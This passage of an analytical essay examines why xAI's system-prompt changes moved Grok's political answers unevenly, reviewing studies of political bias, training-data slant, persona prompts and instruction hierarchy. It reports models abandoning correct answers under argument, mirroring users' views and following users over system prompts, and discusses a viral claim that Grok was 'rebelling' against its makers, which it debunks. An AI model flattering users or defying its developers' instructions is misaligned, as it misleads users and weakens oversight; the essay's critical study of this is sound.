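The arguments were also very short, often a single clause such as a mention of Russia's wish to stop NATO. Alali and colleagues did not test system prompts or role prompts. A stance counted as fixed only if it survived every strategy, so adding strategies could only reduce the count of 118, even though the researchers call their persistence figures lower bounds.

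Longer arguments have a much larger effect. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, had a simulated user talk to 13 assistants for five turns on each of 38 topics, in Brazilian Portuguese. They ran each conversation with users on opposite sides and checked whether the assistant's final position followed the user's. The median rate of mirroring was 50% when the user kept asking for the assistant's opinion, and 79% when the user argued without asking. Most models that seemed to have opinions when asked directly lost them in a sustained debate. Kaur, in *Echoes of Agreement*, likewise found that models consistently shifted their political answers towards the side the prompt argued for.

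A model may have real political preferences and still drop them under pressure. *Who Flips?* reports similar behaviour on questions with a right answer. After seven frontier models had answered a multiple-choice question correctly, the experimenters presented a coherent argument for a wrong option, and the models abandoned the correct answer in 17.5% to 97.3% of cases, depending on the model. It would be strange to conclude that the models lacked the relevant knowledge. But if political preferences give way in the same manner, they can't explain why a prompt fails, since that explanation requires them to hold under pressure.

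*PReSS* (Kabir, Esterling and Dong, 2025) provides the best evidence that some of a model's values are stable. The researchers gave 12 models 19 economic statements from the Political Compass, first alone and then with arguments for and against. Left-leaning models kept their original stance in 48% of cases and reversed it in 52%. The researchers then tried to push models towards the opposite ideology, by prompting and by further training. Stances that had been stable under argument tended to stay the same, while the unstable ones were more likely to change.

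This fits Grok's record quite well. A model might hold some positions firmly and others loosely, and an owner who changed the prompt would move only the loose ones. There are two problems with reading the result as evidence of values. First, the models were mostly small, and a small model that ignores a counter-argument may also ignore an ideological prompt because it follows instructions poorly (the training result avoids this objection). Second, Kabir and colleagues also found that stances were more stable where a model's answers varied less from one sample to the next, which could reflect either a firm value or a well-practised answer.

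Grok's persistence isn't a general trait either. In the role-play scenarios of *PoliticsBench*, none of the eight models' average scores moved more than 8.5 points on a 200-point scale between the first and last stages. Grok's average moved about 8.4 points to the right, and its scores had a standard deviation of about 31 points, nearly four times that of most other models. Grok was therefore among the least predictable models in this study, although it was the most persistent in another. The two studies used different tasks, however, and may have used different versions of Grok.

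### Stable habits and manufactured consistency

DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model, shows how an answer can be stable without reflecting much of a value. When Alali and colleagues asked it about human rights violations against the Uyghurs in Xinjiang, it replied that China follows the law and that the allegations are unfounded and often politically motivated. When they asked again with a counter-argument about mass detention, it gave almost the same reply, repeating several phrases. Its stance on Xinjiang changed under two of the four alternative strategies, but its pro-government positions on Tibet and the South China Sea held under all four. Those two positions easily pass the test of persistence, but they look like a learned official line, which a developer could train into a model without giving it any wider concern for China's interests.

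*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gave 26 models three political tests (the Political Compass, SapplyValues and 8Values), and 96.3% of placements fell in the libertarian-left quadrant. The researchers also tried ten differently worded but equivalent instructions on seven of the models. The choice of model accounted for 90% to 98% of the variation in scores, depending on the scale, and the wording accounted for less than 2%.

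Those percentages depend on what is compared. None of the ten wordings asked the model to lean in any direction, so there was little reason to expect them to change the scores. Bućan and colleagues, who used persona prompts, attributed most of the variation to the prompt instead. The percentage attributed to the model also includes the effect of any consistent trait, such as a tendency to tick "agree".

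That habit can be very strong. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item personality test containing pairs of opposed statements, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, so the anxiety score is the midpoint of the scale plus half the difference between the two answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, answers of 4 and 2 give a score of 4, one point above the midpoint. Answers of 4 and 4 give a score of 3, the midpoint, and provide no information about anxiety. Their average is still one point above the midpoint, and that point measures a bias towards agreeing.

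Meyer and colleagues found that this kind of bias accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models, compared with 9–16% of the differences between people. Five of the models gave the same number for all 300 items. An ordinary reliability check would miss the problem because a model that always agrees is perfectly consistent.

Their result doesn't refute the political findings. They tested personality and attitudes to risk, many of their models were small, and the commercial models were less biased. They also explained differences between models, whereas most models share the left lean. Ceron and colleagues still found the lean when they negated their statements, and Mazeika and colleagues found it when they presented every pair in both orders. Both designs should cancel out a habit of agreeing. Sakhawat and colleagues also provide a partial answer, because models' economic scores on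 the three questionnaires correlated above 0.9, which would be surprising if the scores reflected each test's quirks.

The models' social scores were less consistent across tests. The Political Compass's social axis was almost uncorrelated with the authority scale on SapplyValues (0.03), but fairly strongly correlated with its scale of cultural progressivism (0.72). A "libertarian" label in an audit may therefore mostly reflect the model's views on cultural questions.

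Debevc and colleagues found that the language of the test, the phrasing of the instructions and the format of the answer key each shifted most models' scores by a statistically significant amount. They warn that a test run only a few times may be much less reliable than it appears. These shifts are compatible with the stability that Sakhawat and colleagues report, because a statistically significant shift can still be small compared with the differences between models.

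Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment is a bigger problem for this view, because telling a model that a conservative Republican was asking moved its answers to the right of centre. The models that leaned furthest left by default also tended to move furthest right (a correlation of 0.80). Törnberg and Schimmel argue that a firm ideology should have made those models harder to move. That inference is weaker than it looks, because there were only six models, and if they all end up near the same place, the ones that started further left must move further. But the shift itself still counts against stable values, since a firm commitment should not depend on who is asking.

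### Choices as well as statements

If a model has political values, they should also show up when it makes decisions. Barmettler's comparison of a Swiss questionnaire with 48 real referendums suggests that they often don't. On the questionnaire, the models agreed with the left-wing Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centre party, but on the referendums they agreed with the centre party more, by 22 points. Barmettler warns that part of the change in agreement comes from replacing a four-point scale with a yes or no, although this doesn't explain why the order of the parties changed.

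Perhaps a concrete proposal has drawbacks that an abstract question leaves out. A person with left-wing values can vote against a badly designed left-wing law. Grok's votes are harder to explain this way, since it rejected nearly every proposal, progressive or conservative. A preference for the status quo could be a stable value, but Musk was complaining about a different one.

Sakhawat and colleagues had their 26 models rate the political slant of 1,063 news articles, and tested whether a model's questionnaire scores predicted its mistakes. They found no significant relationship, but with only 26 models, the test could easily have missed a modest one. The mistakes also depend partly on a model's skill at labelling slant.

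The most favourable evidence is again from Mazeika and colleagues. They asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a particular museum, and the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the preferences extend beyond choosing between A and B, but the models were still only stating what they would choose in a hypothetical situation.

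*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* may help to explain the mixed results. Across 11 frontier models, a model's self-reports in one conversation predicted some of its behaviours in another, such as implicit biases from training, but not those that the immediate context strongly influences, such as agreeing with the user. Political answers seem to be a mix of both kinds, because they have a default direction that comes from training but also shift towards the views of whoever is asking.

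### Grok's account of its own resistance

The most popular evidence that Grok has values of its own is Grok's own statements. According to Know Your Meme's *Woke Grok AI* (2025), an X user asked Grok on 1 May 2025 why supporters of Trump's MAGA movement liked its answers less as it got smarter. Grok replied that it aimed for facts and nuance, and that "xAI tried to train me to appeal to the right", but that its focus on truth could frustrate people who expected full agreement. Another user called this the first case of an AI "actively and knowingly rebelling" against its makers, in a post that got more than 39,000 likes in a day.

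Most of the answer was already in the question, which presupposed that Grok was getting smarter, that conservatives were unhappy with it, and that the two were connected. Models tend to go along with a user's framing, and a flattering explanation was the easiest way to do so here. One check would be to ask the opposite question, why Grok had become so much more conservative as it got smarter. If Grok then described how xAI had failed to make it progressive, neither answer would be good evidence.

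The remark about training may well be true. Musk had announced in December 2023 that xAI would move Grok closer to neutral, and people had discussed it on X ever since. Grok could have picked this up from news reports or posts, just as it later took a surname from a meme about itself. A language model can produce such a sentence without any memory of its training, and nothing in the exchange suggests that Grok had such a memory. So even if the remark is accurate, it is not evidence that Grok noticed the attempt and resisted it.

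Models' descriptions of themselves are unreliable in other experiments too. GPT-4o's pairwise choices in *Utility Engineering* implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, yet Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such preferences if asked directly. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, giving a model a persona made its descriptions of itself more consistent between conversations but did not make its behaviour match them. Grok's prompts described it as truth-seeking, so it would be unsurprising if it described itself that way however it behaved.

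Its behaviour soon afterwards doesn't suggest much of a rebellion. By July, after a few new prompt lines, Grok was reportedly recommending Project 2025.

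## The view that the model repeats its training data

A model with no commitments will still lean left if the text it learned from leans left. On this view, Grok endorsed diversity programmes in 2023 because most of the text it had learned from was favourable to them and the people who later rated its answers did not object. xAI then rewrote the instructions but did not change the weights, so the answers stayed much the same.

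This would help to explain why telling a model to distrust its sources works unevenly. A language model keeps no record of which sources its claims came from. Every training document slightly adjusts the same weights, so a claim that appears in a thousand news reports, and again in textbooks and in forum arguments about those reports, becomes a single tendency to treat the claim as true. When xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased, Grok could discount a news story it had just looked up, but it couldn't remove the media's influence from what it had learned in training.

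The stages after pretraining tend to push answers further towards the mainstream. Skeptical Science's *Consensus machines*, an article about chatbots and climate change, explains that post-training narrows many plausible replies to one that is safe and helpful. Many chatbots also search for documents and add excerpts to the prompt, which moves the answer towards whatever those documents support.

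### Garbage or expertise

People who accept this explanation disagree about the quality of the training text. Musk thinks it is bad, and wrote that models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*. He asked X users for "divisive facts", meaning statements that are politically incorrect but true, and proposed that Grok rewrite the corpus, deleting errors and adding missing information, before xAI retrained it on the result. Omissions matter because even a corpus of only true sentences could mislead if its writers had left out true ones they disliked.

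The economist Paul Krugman, in *The Road to MechaHitler*, thinks the training text is mostly fine. When he asked Google about climate change and tax cuts, the AI summary read that climate change is real and mainly caused by people, and that tax cuts rarely, if ever, fully pay for themselves. Krugman calls the models souped-up autocorrect, but he thinks they usually summarise informed opinion quite well. In his view, such answers look left-wing only because the Republican party has adopted positions that informed opinion rejects. He concludes that the only way to move Grok to the right was, in effect, to get it to believe conspiracy theories.

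Dave Lee made a similar argument in a Bloomberg column that TechCentral republished in June 2025. He writes that a model that learns from all the credible research will probably say that the climate crisis is real and urgent, that vaccines are effective, and that diversity programmes have measurable benefits. The last example is a poor one because researchers still dispute how large those benefits are and whether the programmes cause them. Listing them alongside the effectiveness of vaccines is an example of what Musk complains about.

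The philosopher Dan Williams adds a commercial reason why the leaning persists. In an essay quoted in Roper (2026), *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, he calls language models a "technocratising force" that shifts influence back towards experts. Companies hope to make huge profits by selling expert-level intelligence, and partisan or false answers would undermine the product. Musk can post misinformation to his admirers with few consequences, but an equally unreliable chatbot would lose its users, as the news site Hvylya summarises the argument. Hvylya also reports that Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative" and grants that experts are sometimes wrong. His reasoning is strongest for answers that customers can check, and it is much less clear that a company would lose business because its chatbot opposed abortion.

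If all the large models summarise the same experts, they should give similar answers. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, thinks they largely do, because they pretrain on very similar text. His example is a video of an immigration agent fatally shooting a driver in Minneapolis. When conservatives on X asked Grok whether the driver had been trying to run the agent over, it answered that she had not. Matthews reports that the rival models respond similarly.

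Chatbots converge less on policy. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (Financial Times, March 2026), John Burn-Murdoch used tens of thousands of survey responses to test how chatbots steer political conversations. All of them moved people away from extreme positions, as Williams would expect. But Grok moved people towards the centre-right on average, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek moved them about as far towards the centre-left. Expert opinion alone can't explain both shifts, so at least one company's choices must also have had an effect. The result also makes Krugman's conclusion look too strong, because Grok could apparently lean right without embracing conspiracy theories, although the centre-right is some distance from the Republican positions he had in mind.

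### The politics of the training text

Both accounts depend on the training text leaning left. Ceron and colleagues give good evidence that it does, at least for the open models whose training data they could examine. Their count of left- and right-leaning documents might have reflected a quirk of the classifier, so they also checked which news outlets the articles in the web data came from, and found the same imbalance.

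They then tested whether a model's opinions follow its text. For eight policy areas, they had a language model label documents as supporting or opposing a policy, and calculated

(S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. If 75 documents support a larger welfare state and 25 oppose it, the score is 0.5. To score the models, they reused the European voting-advice statements from *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, one of which called for free childcare at least three days a week, and collected 2,160 answers to each. The average correlation between a model's scores and those of its training text was 0.88. Law and order, where the documents generally had the weakest overall stance, was also where the models had the weakest opinions.

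Each correlation rests on only eight data points. A more serious problem is that the pretraining corpora's scores correlated with each other at 0.96 on average, even though Ceron and colleagues had picked models whose training data did not overlap. If a model correlates at 0.88 with its own corpus, and that corpus correlates at 0.96 with another, the model must correlate at 0.71 or higher with the other corpus, which it has never seen. So the match doesn't show that a particular model got its opinions from its own training text, and Ceron and colleagues state that their results are not causal.

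The similarity between corpora could explain why rival companies' chatbots resemble each other. It also suggests that ordinary filtering of web text does little to change its politics. In more heavily filtered collections, the strength of support for some foreign and economic policies differed, but the overall direction was the same.

These counts don't show whether Musk or Krugman is right, because a careful report on sea levels that ends by calling for lower emissions and a sloppy rant that calls for the same thing would both count as support for environmental protection. The topics also suggest that much of the imbalance concerns values, since facts alone can't settle most arguments about gun laws, for example. Documents on minority rights and gender equality were characteristic of the left-leaning group, and those on taxation, Christianity and gun laws of the right-leaning one.

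### What post-training adds

Faulborn and colleagues compared pretrained models with instruction-tuned ones. They wrote each of 89 political statements in three versions, one of them with its meaning reversed, and combined each version with ten different introductions. They put every combination to 11 models three times, which produced 88,110 answers. A model's net agreement with a side is the share of that side's statements it agrees with minus the share it disagrees with. The bias score is then

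(net agreement with the right − net agreement with the left) / 2

which runs from −1 for the left to +1 for the right. A model that agrees with everything scores zero, so this measure avoids the problem that Meyer and colleagues found in personality tests.

All the pretrained models scored close to zero. In all three open-weight families (Llama, Falcon and Mistral), instruction tuning moved the models clearly to the left. No model was clearly on the right, and even the most biased ones were far from the extreme.

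This seems at first to count against Musk's account. If models are neutral after reading the internet and move left only when a company trains them to be assistants, then the lean must come from the company's own examples and ratings. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) describes similar results from an earlier study of American opinion questions, in which pretrained models leaned conservative and training on human ratings shifted models left.

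But a pretrained model's score of zero may not mean the model is neutral, because averaging can cancel out left-wing and right-wing answers. One small Llama model scored moderately left-wing when the introduction asked for its opinion, and strongly right-wing when the introduction asked it to "please respond". Pretrained models are also bad at following instructions, so their answers are noisy.

OLMo 3, the one model that Ceron and colleagues could follow through every training stage, already leaned in its final direction after pretraining. But its instruction-tuning examples had a significantly stronger slant than the pretraining text on five of the eight policy areas, including social welfare and what the researchers call a liberal society. In the next set of training data, which teaches the model which of two answers people prefer, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones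 by more than four to one. These findings cover only one family of models, and Faulborn and colleagues tested models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Still, both studies suggest that Musk can't blame models' political leanings entirely on the internet.

Fulay and colleagues reported in 2024 that when they trained reward models, which score answers during post-training, to give true statements higher scores, the models also came to score left-leaning political statements higher. Krugman could take this as confirmation that the truth leans left. Musk could answer that somebody had to choose which true statements to include, and that a model may pick up the style and interests of the people who chose them. A high score for a left-wing statement about what society owes the poor does not show that the statement is true.

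### Larger models

In 2025, X users complained that Grok was getting more "woke" as it got smarter. Gurgurov and colleagues found something similar when they gave the Political Compass test to seven instruction-tuned models in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the instructions. Within each model family, the larger models were generally further towards the libertarian left. The smaller version of Aya Expanse, a multilingual model, landed in several quadrants depending on the language, while the version with four times as many weights landed in the libertarian-left quadrant in nearly every language. Slovenian, Turkish, Polish and Persian were exceptions to the general pattern, with some results staying near the centre or moving to the right.

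Faulborn and colleagues found almost no effect of model size in the Llama and Falcon families, possibly because they tested older models over a narrower range of sizes.

Krugman would presumably say that larger models know more and so come closer to informed opinion. But most Political Compass questions are about values, so better knowledge of facts is an odd explanation for a change in the score. A larger model may equally absorb more of the slant of its training text or post-training. Part of the trend may not be political, since a model that partly guesses ends up near the centre of this test.

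### The language of the prompt

If a model draws on its training text, asking in a different language should change its answers, because people write different things in different languages. Alali and colleagues translated their questions into the main languages of the countries concerned, for the 18 issues where this made sense. Across seven models, translation changed the stance 30 times, a counter-argument 27 times, arguments for both sides 25 times, and reversed framing 15 times. The other methods covered all 24 issues, so translation's lead is larger as a rate. It changed about 24% of the stances it could have changed, compared with 16% for a counter-argument. Some of that gap is an artefact, because disputes between two countries had two translations, and a change in either one counted.

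The most striking results came from disputes between countries. Seven issues involved countries with different languages, and in 36.7% of those cases the model's stance reversed when the language changed. GPT-4o-mini supported Greece in the dispute over the Aegean islands when asked in Greek, and Turkey when asked in Turkish. Alali and colleagues suggest that a Turkish prompt makes the model rely more on Turkish text, which mostly takes Turkey's side.

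The language experiment's results could also come from models adapting their answers to whoever seems to be asking, as Törnberg and Schimmel showed with Republicans and Democrats. A question in Turkish probably comes from a Turk, so the experiment can't separate this effect from that of the training text. A possible test would be to ask in English but introduce the asker as Turkish, and then to ask in Turkish but introduce the asker as Greek. If the answer follows the language, it probably comes from the training text. If it follows the introduction, the model is adapting to the asker.

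On either explanation, the result counts against the idea that models simply report expert opinion, because an economist's estimate doesn't change when someone translates it into Polish. Gurgurov and colleagues found significant differences between languages in every model they tested. For the larger Aya Expanse model, 53 of the 91 language pairs differed on the social axis and 44 on the economic one. Answers in English were usually among the furthest left, so Musk and his American followers may have been seeing most models at their most progressive.

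### Grok's fact-checks on X

Williams relies heavily on a study of Grok. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, analysed 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that X users made to Grok and Perplexity, a rival AI service, between February and September 2025. Both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Many more Republicans than Democrats asked Grok for these checks, so a tendency to agree with users is unlikely to explain its ratings.

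The asymmetry may have arisen because Republican accounts posted more false claims or because the bots judged their posts more harshly. Users also chose which posts to check, and supporters of both parties chose Republican posts more often, so these posts are not a fair sample of what each side writes. Renault and colleagues note that professional fact-checkers and crowds of lay raters had found the same asymmetry in earlier research. Musk could dismiss the professionals as part of the legacy media, but that objection is harder to make against the crowds.

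The individual verdicts were much less reliable than the overall pattern. In a sample of 100 posts, the Grok bot agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to only 52.6% of the posts that both had checked, and on 13.6% one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. Two bots summarising a single expert consensus should agree more often, but many of these posts probably had no clear consensus to summarise, given how often the fact-checkers disagreed.

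Grok did better through the API, where its agreement with the fact-checkers was not significantly different from their agreement with each other. Something about the version on X seems to have made it less accurate. xAI's system prompt is an obvious possible cause, but so are the surrounding threads and the posts the bot could search.

The study period includes July 2025, when xAI instructed Grok to assume that the media are biased. Over the whole period, Grok still rated Republican posts more harshly. This fits the idea that an instruction can't remove what a model has learned, but the eight-month total doesn't show how Grok rated posts during the few weeks when the instruction was in effect.

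### A factual question and a moral one

Krugman's question about tax cuts shows how to tell an accurate answer from a slanted one. Tax revenue is the tax rate multiplied by taxable income. If a government cuts the rate from 40% to 35%, taxable income has to be about 14% higher than it would have been without the cut (40/35 ≈ 1.14) for the cut to pay for itself. Economists can estimate whether that happened, though they may disagree about what income would have been otherwise. A conservative who doubts the answer "rarely, if ever" can test it by looking for cases in which revenue recovered.

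The same question also illustrates how an answer could become slanted. Google's answer included the point that tax cuts can stimulate some activity and recover part of the lost revenue. Without that point, every remaining sentence could still have been true, but a reader would have understood the issue less well. If the answer had added that tax cuts are therefore bad policy, it would have gone beyond the evidence, because a government may want lower taxes even if they cost money. The possibility of omissions is Musk's best argument, and a single question can't rule them out. One way to check is to ask questions on which the expert view is unwelcome to the left, such as whether rent control reduces the supply of rented housing. A model that summarises experts will report that view just as readily, while a model with a left-wing slant will hedge.

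Alali and colleagues asked nine models whether religion should play a role in the organisation of social life and politics. Seven answered no, while Grok-3-mini and Mistral 7B answered yes. Some facts are relevant, such as how religious minorities fare under different constitutions, but two people could agree on all of them and still give opposite answers, so neither answer is accurate or inaccurate.

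Krugman's explanation therefore doesn't work for this question. A model may well have learned what most experts on religion and politics think, but repeating their preference would only pass on their values, which makes the expert-consensus account a version of the slanted-corpus account. Musk's explanation also has a problem here, because a slant has to be measured against some baseline. A "no" would be unremarkable in France and unusual in Saudi Arabia, and the internet contains text from both.

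The models' answers were not very firm, since five of the nine changed their answer when the wording changed slightly. Faulborn and colleagues give a similar example on welfare. GPT-3.5 agreed that people who can work but refuse to should not expect society's support, which counts as right-wing. It also agreed that the government should do more to ensure that everyone is provided for, which counts as left-wing. A voter could consistently believe both, so a model's position on such a subject can depend on which statement the researcher chose.

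Grok's endorsement of diversity programmes was largely a moral answer, like the ones about religion. Krugman overlooks that a company can change such answers without making its chatbot less accurate.

### Answers that moved

Both versions of this view have trouble explaining why xAI's prompts sometimes worked. In the New York Times test, Grok's answer about the number of genders went from "potentially infinite" to two over three days of prompt changes. Expert opinion did not change in those three days, and neither did the training data if the reporters used the same model throughout, so neither can explain the new answer.

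Defenders of the training-data view can reply that the corpus contains every kind of opinion, so a model trained on it learns to continue both conservative and progressive editorials. The training data then determines which answers are available and which is the default, and a prompt can make the model give a different one. This is more plausible than the claim that a model can only repeat the majority opinion, but it no longer offers a simple explanation of why prompts fail. Its defenders also have to explain why one prompt changes the model's answer and another doesn't.

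Grok's answers also didn't change in the way Krugman's version predicts. If expert consensus holds the answers in place, they should be hardest to move on subjects where experts agree and evidence matters, and easiest to move on pure questions of value. Economics has more settled findings than the ethics of abortion, yet the rightward shift by 11 July was mainly in Grok's answers on government and the economy, not in those on social issues. This test is rough, since survey questions about the economy often involve values too, such as how much the government should spend on the poor.

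The slanted-corpus version is a slightly better explanation. In the data that Ceron and colleagues examined, taxation and markets were typical subjects of right-leaning text, so a model pushed towards independence from the media would have plenty of conservative economics to draw on. The instruction-tuning examples also strengthened the slant on a liberal society but not on liberal economic policy, which might make social answers harder to shift. However, they strengthened the slant on social welfare too, and the legal side of abortion was another typical subject of right-leaning text. OLMo 3 is also a different model from Grok, and xAI has not published the data needed for the same comparison.

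Grok can also answer from text that was never in its training data. When Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts before choosing a side on Israel, its opinion came from that search. A prompt that tells Grok which sources to trust can change what it looks for and how it weighs the results. An instruction about the media might therefore have a large effect when Grok searches for an answer and very little when it answers from its weights, even if its training text was equally slanted on both kinds of question.

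## The view that a system prompt is a weak means of control

xAI used the same few lines of text to try to correct both the answers Grok gives from its weights and those it bases on posts and web pages it has just retrieved. That may have been a mistake, because a system prompt may be a poor way to control a chatbot, whatever the chatbot learned in training. The prompt's wording may be too vague to favour either side, the user's words may outweigh it, and its effect may fade in a long conversation or disappear when the user argues back.

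### How a system prompt acts on an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one and adds it to the text. A system prompt affects this process only as text that comes before the question. Suppose a model would begin its answer to a question about the minimum wage with "Yes" 70% of the time. An extra line in the system prompt might lower that to 60%. The line doesn't change the model's weights, and nothing checks the finished answer against it unless the developer has added a separate filter.

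All the other text affects the same probabilities. For every new token, components of the model called attention heads divide their attention among the earlier tokens, in shares that add up to 1. The system prompt therefore competes with the user's question, Grok's own earlier replies, the X thread where the user brought in Grok, and any pages Grok has retrieved. A 300-word prompt makes up three quarters of a 400-word text but only 3% of a 10,000-word one. Attention heads don't weight all tokens equally, so a prompt can have far more influence than its length suggests.

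The model also has to learn in post-training to treat a system prompt as more than an opening paragraph. How strongly the prompt affects the output therefore depends partly on the model's weights and varies between models.

### Evidence added to a prior

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a way to put numbers on this. They treat the text in front of a model as evidence about how it should behave, which the model adds to the tendency it started with. The addition works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities:

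log [P(c | x) / P(c′ | x)] = log [P(c) / P(c′)] + log [P(x | c) / P(x | c′)]

Here c is a behaviour, such as answering like a conservative, c′ is any other behaviour, and x is the text of the prompt. The first term on the right is the prior, the model's tendency before it reads the prompt. The last term is the evidence, which measures how much better the prompt fits c than c′.

An illustration with made-up numbers shows how this works. Suppose a model gives the left-leaning answer to some question 95 times in 100. The odds are 19 to 1, and the log-odds are 2.94. A vague directive worth 1 unit of evidence for the other side brings the log-odds down to 1.94, and the model still gives the left-leaning answer about 87% of the time. A persona prompt worth 5 units brings them down to −2.06, and the left-leaning share falls to about 11%. The same two prompts have quite different effects on questions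 where the model starts out less certain:

| Left-leaning answers without a prompt | With a vague directive (1 unit) | With a persona prompt (5 units) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87% | 11% |
| 80% | 60% | 3% |
| 55% | 31% | 1% |

The directive reverses the usual answer only on the last question. Someone who recorded only the most common answer to each question would conclude that the directive had worked on one subject and failed on two, even though its push was the same each time. This fits Kabir and colleagues' finding that stances that were already unstable were the easiest to change.

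Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on personas that assistants normally avoid, including a psychopath, a narcissist and a moral nihilist. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, whether various statements were something it would say. Before each question they placed up to 128 example exchanges with answers that matched the persona. As they added examples, the model's answers changed little at first, then rapidly, and then levelled off, following the S-shaped curve the formula predicts. Each new example had slightly less influence than the one before. In conditions not used to fit the formula, the predicted probabilities correlated with the real ones at 0.98. The researchers could also predict roughly how many examples it would take to switch the model to the persona's answers.

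They also changed the model's internal activations directly to push it towards a persona. This acted like a change in the prior, so the model needed fewer examples to adopt the persona. The result suggests that the effects of the starting tendency and the prompt add together.

All three models in the study were small, though, and the evidence consisted of worked examples. A directive such as "be independent" is a different sort of text, and nobody has measured how many units of evidence it equals. The formula also doesn't specify where the prior comes from. It could be a stable value or a residue of the training text, so this account conflicts with those explanations less than it might seem to. It adds the possibility that the prior was ordinary and there was too little evidence to shift it.

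Weak evidence alone can't explain why about a third of Grok's answers in the New York Times test moved to the left. A weak push to the right would leave many answers almost unchanged, but it wouldn't move any to the left. The same line of the system prompt must have counted as evidence for the right on some subjects and for the left on others.

### What xAI's lines asked for

The prompt's wording makes this quite plausible. xAI permitted "politically incorrect" claims only if they were well substantiated, so the effect depended on which claims Grok rated that way. If Grok has learned from its training text that right-wing violence is deadlier, it would not rate the opposite claim as well substantiated, and the permission wouldn't apply. The line should help where Grok rated a claim as true but avoided stating it because it was impolite. Musk's complaint in June 2025, however, was about an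 answer that Grok gave and rated as true.

The line on media bias was narrower than the news coverage suggested. In the Grok 4 prompt that Willison obtained, it was part of an item about controversial questions that require a search of the web or X. Read literally, it did not apply when Grok answered from its weights. It also covered only "subjective viewpoints", so Grok could still accept a newspaper's report of a study or a casualty figure. It did not specify a direction for the bias, so a model that followed it faithfully would discount conservative and liberal commentators alike.

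xAI's later line about "independent analysis" had an even odder effect. It asked for Grok's "own reasoned perspective", which was a sensible way to stop Grok from looking up Musk's opinions. But once those opinions are gone, the answer depends on the weights and on whatever else Grok finds. In the terms of the formula, the line removes some evidence and leaves the prior in charge, which is no help to an owner who dislikes the prior.

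Asking for neutrality has a similar problem. Debevc and colleagues tried a centrist instruction, which made the models' answers milder but hardly changed which way they leaned, as if their usual left-leaning answers already counted as centrist. The instruction gave the models evidence about how emphatic to be, but not about which side to take.

xAI's most specific lines, on Musk and Trump in February 2025 and on South Africa in May, had clearer effects.

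The "politically incorrect" line in Grok's system prompt is an exception. If it had only permitted well-supported claims, removing it should have made little difference, yet Grok's answers then moved sharply to the left. The most likely reason is that the phrase itself makes certain opinions more probable, whatever the rest of the sentence requires, because the model has read many people who announce that they are about to be politically incorrect and then tend to express such opinions. A line's wording can therefore have a strong effect even when its instruction has a weak one, and the person who wrote it may be thinking only about the instruction.

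### Competition from the user

Even when the system prompt is clear, a model can follow a contrary instruction from the user instead. OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec gave the developer's instructions priority over the user's when the two conflict. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models kept to that order. They used 100 ordinary writing tasks and six pairs of contradictory rules, such as "at least ten sentences" and "fewer than five sentences". They put one rule in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, and a program checked which rule the output satisfied.

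The six models followed a single rule in roughly 75% to 91% of cases when nothing contradicted it. When the user's message contained the opposite rule, they followed the system prompt in only 9.6% to 45.8% of cases, depending on the model. Some of the remaining outputs satisfied neither rule. The models rarely pointed out the conflict. They also favoured some rules regardless of which had priority; all six, for instance, favoured lower case over capitals.

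When Geng and colleagues labelled the two rules and stated which took priority, the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from about 20% to 77%. The statement worked about as well in the user's message, so its clarity mattered more than its placement. A company can't label rules like this in practice, because it doesn't know what its users will ask for.

These models date from 2024, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The two OpenAI models, which OpenAI had trained to rank instructions by their source, scored highest, so developers can evidently train a model to give the system prompt more authority. The rules were also about format, and a model could follow one only by breaking the other. Political conflicts are usually less direct. A user who writes "we all know the left is more violent, right?" pushes the answer in one direction without giving an order. Törnberg and Schimmel moved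 models' survey answers past the centre with only a few words about who was asking.

Left-leaning users may also influence models more than right-leaning users do. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (November 2026) used conversations reconstructed from the website Debate.org as well as controlled experiments. Models were more likely to adopt a left-leaning user's position than a right-leaning user's, across topics and several model families. The difference remained when the experimenters varied the user's stance separately from the user's politics, so the models were not just agreeing with left-wing positions.

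This is compatible with the larger shift that Törnberg and Schimmel found for Republican askers. They measured movement away from a left-leaning default, whereas the debate study measured whether the model came to agree with the user. If Grok has the same asymmetry, progressive users will weaken the effect of a prompt that pushes it to the right more than conservative users will strengthen it. Further training on different political material substantially changed the asymmetry.

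### Whether the effect lasts

A prompt can also work at the start of a conversation and lose its effect later. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, measured this in two models that are now old, LLaMA 2 70B and GPT-3.5. They had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". They then went back and replaced the message at each round with a test question, and a program checked whether the reply still followed the prompt.

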